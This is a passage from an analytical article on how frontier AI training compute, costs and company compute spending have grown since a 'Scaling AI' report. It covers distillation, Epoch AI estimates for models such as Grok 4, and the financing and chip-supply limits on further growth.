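Later figures show the same pattern. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) covers the organizations and individuals behind 80% of the site's downloads. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters received 92% of downloads. Text encoders made up more than 45% of the total, and decoders, the type of model behind most chatbots, made up 9.5%. The analysis suggests that people may mostly use large language models through companies' paid services.

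Small models were still downloaded far more than large ones in 2026. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026), models with more than 70 billion parameters made up 3% of downloads in the first seven months of the year. A small encoder released years earlier, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had about 1.55 billion downloads in that time, and no model published in 2026 reached the top 25.

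The preference for small models that Lohn noticed is therefore real and lasting, at least among people who download models. But it doesn't seem to restrain the largest training runs, because compute at the frontier was growing four- to fivefold a year in 2023, when small models already dominated downloads.

### Distillation

Small models can also get their abilities from large ones. In distillation, developers use a larger model's outputs to train a smaller one to behave similarly. Lohn's example is Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made in 2023 by training the smallest LLaMA on a few hundred dollars' worth of text from an OpenAI model. Human evaluators judged Alpaca comparable to the OpenAI model on diverse tasks.

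Other researchers soon found that Alpaca had learned the larger model's writing style more than its knowledge. Later work improved the method and narrowed the gap again. Lohn expected distillation to work best for narrow tasks, because answering questions on any subject may require many parameters just to store the information.

Distillation can make a large training run easier to justify. A company can train one expensive model and use it to produce many small ones, each cheap to run and suited to a particular job. Customers who only want small models then help pay for the original run.

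But competitors can do the same with outputs they buy. If a few hundred dollars' worth of text is enough to copy a useful part of a model that cost $100 million, a rival can charge less because it doesn't have that cost to recover, and the original developer may struggle to earn back its investment. Lohn left open which effect would be stronger. Either way, someone still has to train the large model first, so the many small models on the market don't show that large ones have become unnecessary.

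### The case for extra scrutiny

Lohn's advice to examine further investment more closely doesn't depend on a slowdown. If a budget ten times larger brings a modest improvement, whoever pays for it should ask what the improvement is worth. A slowdown would strengthen the advice if it happened because developers had come to see larger runs as a poor investment, but the cause of the bend around 2018 is uncertain.

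It also gives governments little reason to expect risks from scaling to recede unless they intervene. Even at the slower rate that Epoch AI found after the bend, 4.2-fold a year, frontier training runs would use about 74 times as much compute after three years.

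## What happened to training runs and compute spending after the report?

The largest training runs kept growing quickly for at least a year and a half after "Scaling AI" came out. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. The trend in 2026 is much less clear, because the largest run with a public estimate dates from July 2025. Companies' total spending on compute has grown to many times the cost of any known run.

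### The largest known runs

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of most of the leading models up to mid-2025:

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ |

Training compute grew 22-fold in the 23 months between GPT-4 and Grok 3, or 5-fold a year. Grok 4 used only slightly more than Grok 3, so growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 averaged about 4-fold a year. At the rate OpenAI described in 2018, compute would have grown about 300-fold between GPT-4 and Grok 4. As Lohn had expected, developers trained substantially larger models without returning to that earlier pace.

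Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in September 2026, according to Epoch AI. If nobody had trained a larger model by then, average growth since GPT-4 would have fallen to about 2.5-fold a year. But the lack of a larger known run may reflect secrecy more than a real pause. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), data on proprietary frontier models are limited after early 2025.

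The hardware for larger runs exists. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest now, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, the A100's successor. If the whole data center trained one model as efficiently as Epoch AI assumes for Grok 4, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about a week. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, said in a May 2026 filing that it was training Grok 5 there (quoted in Willison, 2026). Runs larger than Grok 4's have therefore probably taken place, but their size isn't public.

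### What Grok 4 cost

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. Pricing the same run with Lohn's formula, which assumes A100s, shows how much cheaper computing became:

| Basis | GPU-hours | Price per GPU-hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 at list price | 852 million | $4.10 | $3.5 billion |
| A100 with a three-year commitment | 852 million | $1.45 | $1.2 billion |
| H100 at rental prices | 246 million | About $2 | $490 million |

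An H100 cost somewhat more per hour than Lohn's discounted A100, but on these figures it did about 3.5 times as much work, so a dollar bought about 2.5 times as much compute.

Epoch AI also reached $490 million by adding the cost of electricity to the value that the chips lost during training. But both methods use the same estimate of chip-hours, which relies on vague public statements from xAI. That estimate also implies that each H100 averaged 57% of its maximum speed at the usual 16-bit precision, which is high. At 40%, the run would have needed about 350 million chip-hours and cost about $700 million.

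Cottier and colleagues put the comparable cost of GPT-4 at $40 million, so Grok 4 cost about 12 times as much and used about 24 times the compute. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's database to show that the cost of the most expensive run to date has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, after inflation.

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues forecast that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if the trend continued. Extrapolating from GPT-4 at their growth rate gives about $310 million for July 2025, so Grok 4 cost more than the trend predicted. The record in Poleg's data, which extend to July 2026, was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The next record would need to cost only about twice as much as Grok 4 for the forecast to come true.

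### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's releases in 2025 seemed to support Lohn's view that developers were losing interest in scale. Each new generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before, so GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. Instead, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, it probably used less than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier and disappointed many people. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

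In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as this estimate predicted for a model with ten times GPT-4's compute, so it doesn't show that larger models had stopped improving. The tenfold figure is uncertain. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at only three times GPT-4's compute, but it inferred that figure from benchmark scores, so the figure can't be used to judge whether the scores were good for the compute.

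A model that matches the trend can still disappoint. On Lohn's curve, spending ten times GPT-4's budget raises the pass rate only from 74% to about 80%. Customers may barely notice that improvement, especially if a competitor has found a cheaper way to achieve a larger one.

OpenAI had also found a way to train models with less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers first train a model on large amounts of text, which is called pretraining. They then improve its behavior in post-training, which until 2024 typically used about a hundredth as much compute. Around September 2024, new post-training methods taught models to reason through a problem before answering. Epoch AI estimates that with these methods, a model could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. For example, a developer who would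 have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result for $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time, the data and the compute for experiments. Post-training a larger model takes longer because the model has to attempt many problems during training, and each attempt uses more compute. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something soon, because Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding.

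A shortage of chips made the choice harder. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve users and run experiments. Few companies had enough chips in one place, and training across several sites is less efficient. Multiplying training compute by 100 every two years would require a company to expand its capacity tenfold each year, which You considered unrealistic.

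Lohn, by then back at CSET, told Transformer that the decision was economic because companies had to divide their compute between pretraining, post-training and inference. He said of xAI's approach with Grok 4, "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy." Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

Lohn's description fits the best models of the period well. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of at most about 1.6-fold a year. The models trained with the most compute were often not the best. Lohn's case for ingenuity over scale looks stronger when judged by the best models than by the record training runs.

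OpenAI's compute budget for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, despite diminishing returns. GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller. OpenAI had shifted compute to uses that brought larger gains. The size of the final run can also understate the compute that went into a model. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's training should count toward the smaller one's total.

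Epoch AI expected the shift away from pretraining to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. It could grow that fast only while it was a small part of the total, and Epoch AI thought the pace would last little more than a year. It predicted GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, while You didn't expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but leading companies rarely publish their training compute, so these predictions are hard to check.

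### The whole compute budget

Lohn measured investment by the cost of training one model, which leaves out most of what developers spend. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' spending on final training runs with their total spending on research compute. Two of the companies were Chinese and had disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. For these two, Denain and Wu converted FLOP into dollars with essentially the same formula as Lohn.

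| Company | Research compute budget | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. OpenAI's final runs cost about $500 million in total in 2024. The final runs' shares of spending are uncertain, particularly for MiniMax, where a single video model accounts for about 40% of the estimated training compute. Chips also tend to sit idle more often during experiments, so the final runs' share of the computation may be larger than their share of the spending.

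OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI's total computing power had grown about 17-fold in two years. For 2026, it committed to spending about $50 billion on compute, roughly three times as much as in 2025. That would pay for about 100 training runs the size of Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates cost $490 million.

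Anthropic's compute spending started lower than OpenAI's but has grown faster, by about 4-fold a year compared with 3-fold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Its spending of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 compares with $433 million for all of 2023. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take about four months to spend the $13.25 billion that Lohn and Musser had thought improbable for a single model. But Anthropic's total includes training all its models and running them for customers.

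The sales pay for much of the hardware. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The projects in Lohn and Musser's comparison, such as the Apollo program, had no paying customers. A company that can sell access to its models can spend much more on compute than one that treats training as a research expense.

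Revenue doesn't remove the constraint, however. Sacra, a research firm for investors, calculated that Anthropic's revenue fell from 2.08 times its compute spending in the second quarter to 1.72 times in the third. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to a $2 billion charge for matching donations and to $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity reserved years ahead. It has also signed leases and purchase commitments worth about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, and will have to keep growing to pay for them.

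In one contract, Anthropic agreed to rent capacity at Colossus 1 and 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, although either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. The contract illustrates the trade-off Lohn described, because SpaceX could have used those chips to train its own models. Two months' rent is about five times the estimated cost of Grok 4, so a developer that keeps a large data center for itself now gives up a great deal of income.

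### Is money now the limit?

Most of the money for data centers comes from five companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. They held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their combined capital expenditure grew about 70% a year from the release of GPT-4 to early 2026, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment, grew only 23% a year. Epoch AI projected that capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, though reasonable changes to the method move the date by a quarter or so. Oracle had already passed that point when the projection was made, while Microsoft was not projected to reach it until 2028.

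In July 2026, the financial data company FactSet (2026) reported analysts' estimates that the five companies would probably invest more than $690 billion in their 2026 financial years, over 80% more than the year before. It expected free cash flow, the cash left after that investment, to approach zero or turn negative at all of them except Alphabet and Microsoft.

A company that invests more than its cash flow can still be profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data center over its useful life, but it needs outside money to keep expanding. The five companies' new borrowing rose from 9% of capital expenditure in the 2024 financial year to 32% in the year to mid-2026. Alphabet also announced an $84.75 billion share sale, about half of it for general purposes such as AI infrastructure. Lenders consider some of the five riskier than others. The rating agency S&P downgraded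 Oracle in July to its lowest investment-grade rating, citing rising capital expenditure, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers.

Developers can borrow too, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) shows. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure program in November 2025, when its annual revenue was running below $9 billion. Investors have since lent nearly that much, with $34.5 billion for Google's AI chips and $15.2 billion for five data centers. Separate companies own the equipment and buildings and use Anthropic's payments to repay the debt. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in frontier compute.

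The loans are weaker evidence of confidence in Anthropic than their size suggests. Broadcom, which profits when Anthropic uses more of these chips, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google partially guaranteed the data centers. The arrangement can expand only as long as suppliers are willing to take on this risk. Only $4.5 billion, less than a tenth of the total, had no such support, and investors charged 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed chip debt. Part of that difference is because the lenders without support are repaid last.

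Anthropic also sought to raise money on the stock market. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in November, proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. That would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, enough to pay for about a year and a half of compute at the third quarter's rate of spending.

For now, chip supply seems to limit developers at least as much as money does. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6-fold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Despite record investment, the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). By May, the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Lohn and Musser had expected falling prices to give developers a little more time, but prices can rise during a shortage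 even as chips improve.

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than chip production by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15 to 20% of it at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80% within five years. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, they will reach that share in about three years.

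After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry did the same. Chip performance per dollar has been improving by about 49% a year, so spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI considers plausible, annual investment would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of current US GDP. In 2022, Lohn and Musser made the same kind of argument about a single training run. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated the economy, but it doesn't expect progress to stop without that growth. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would keep adding chips for years, and each new generation would provide more compute per dollar.
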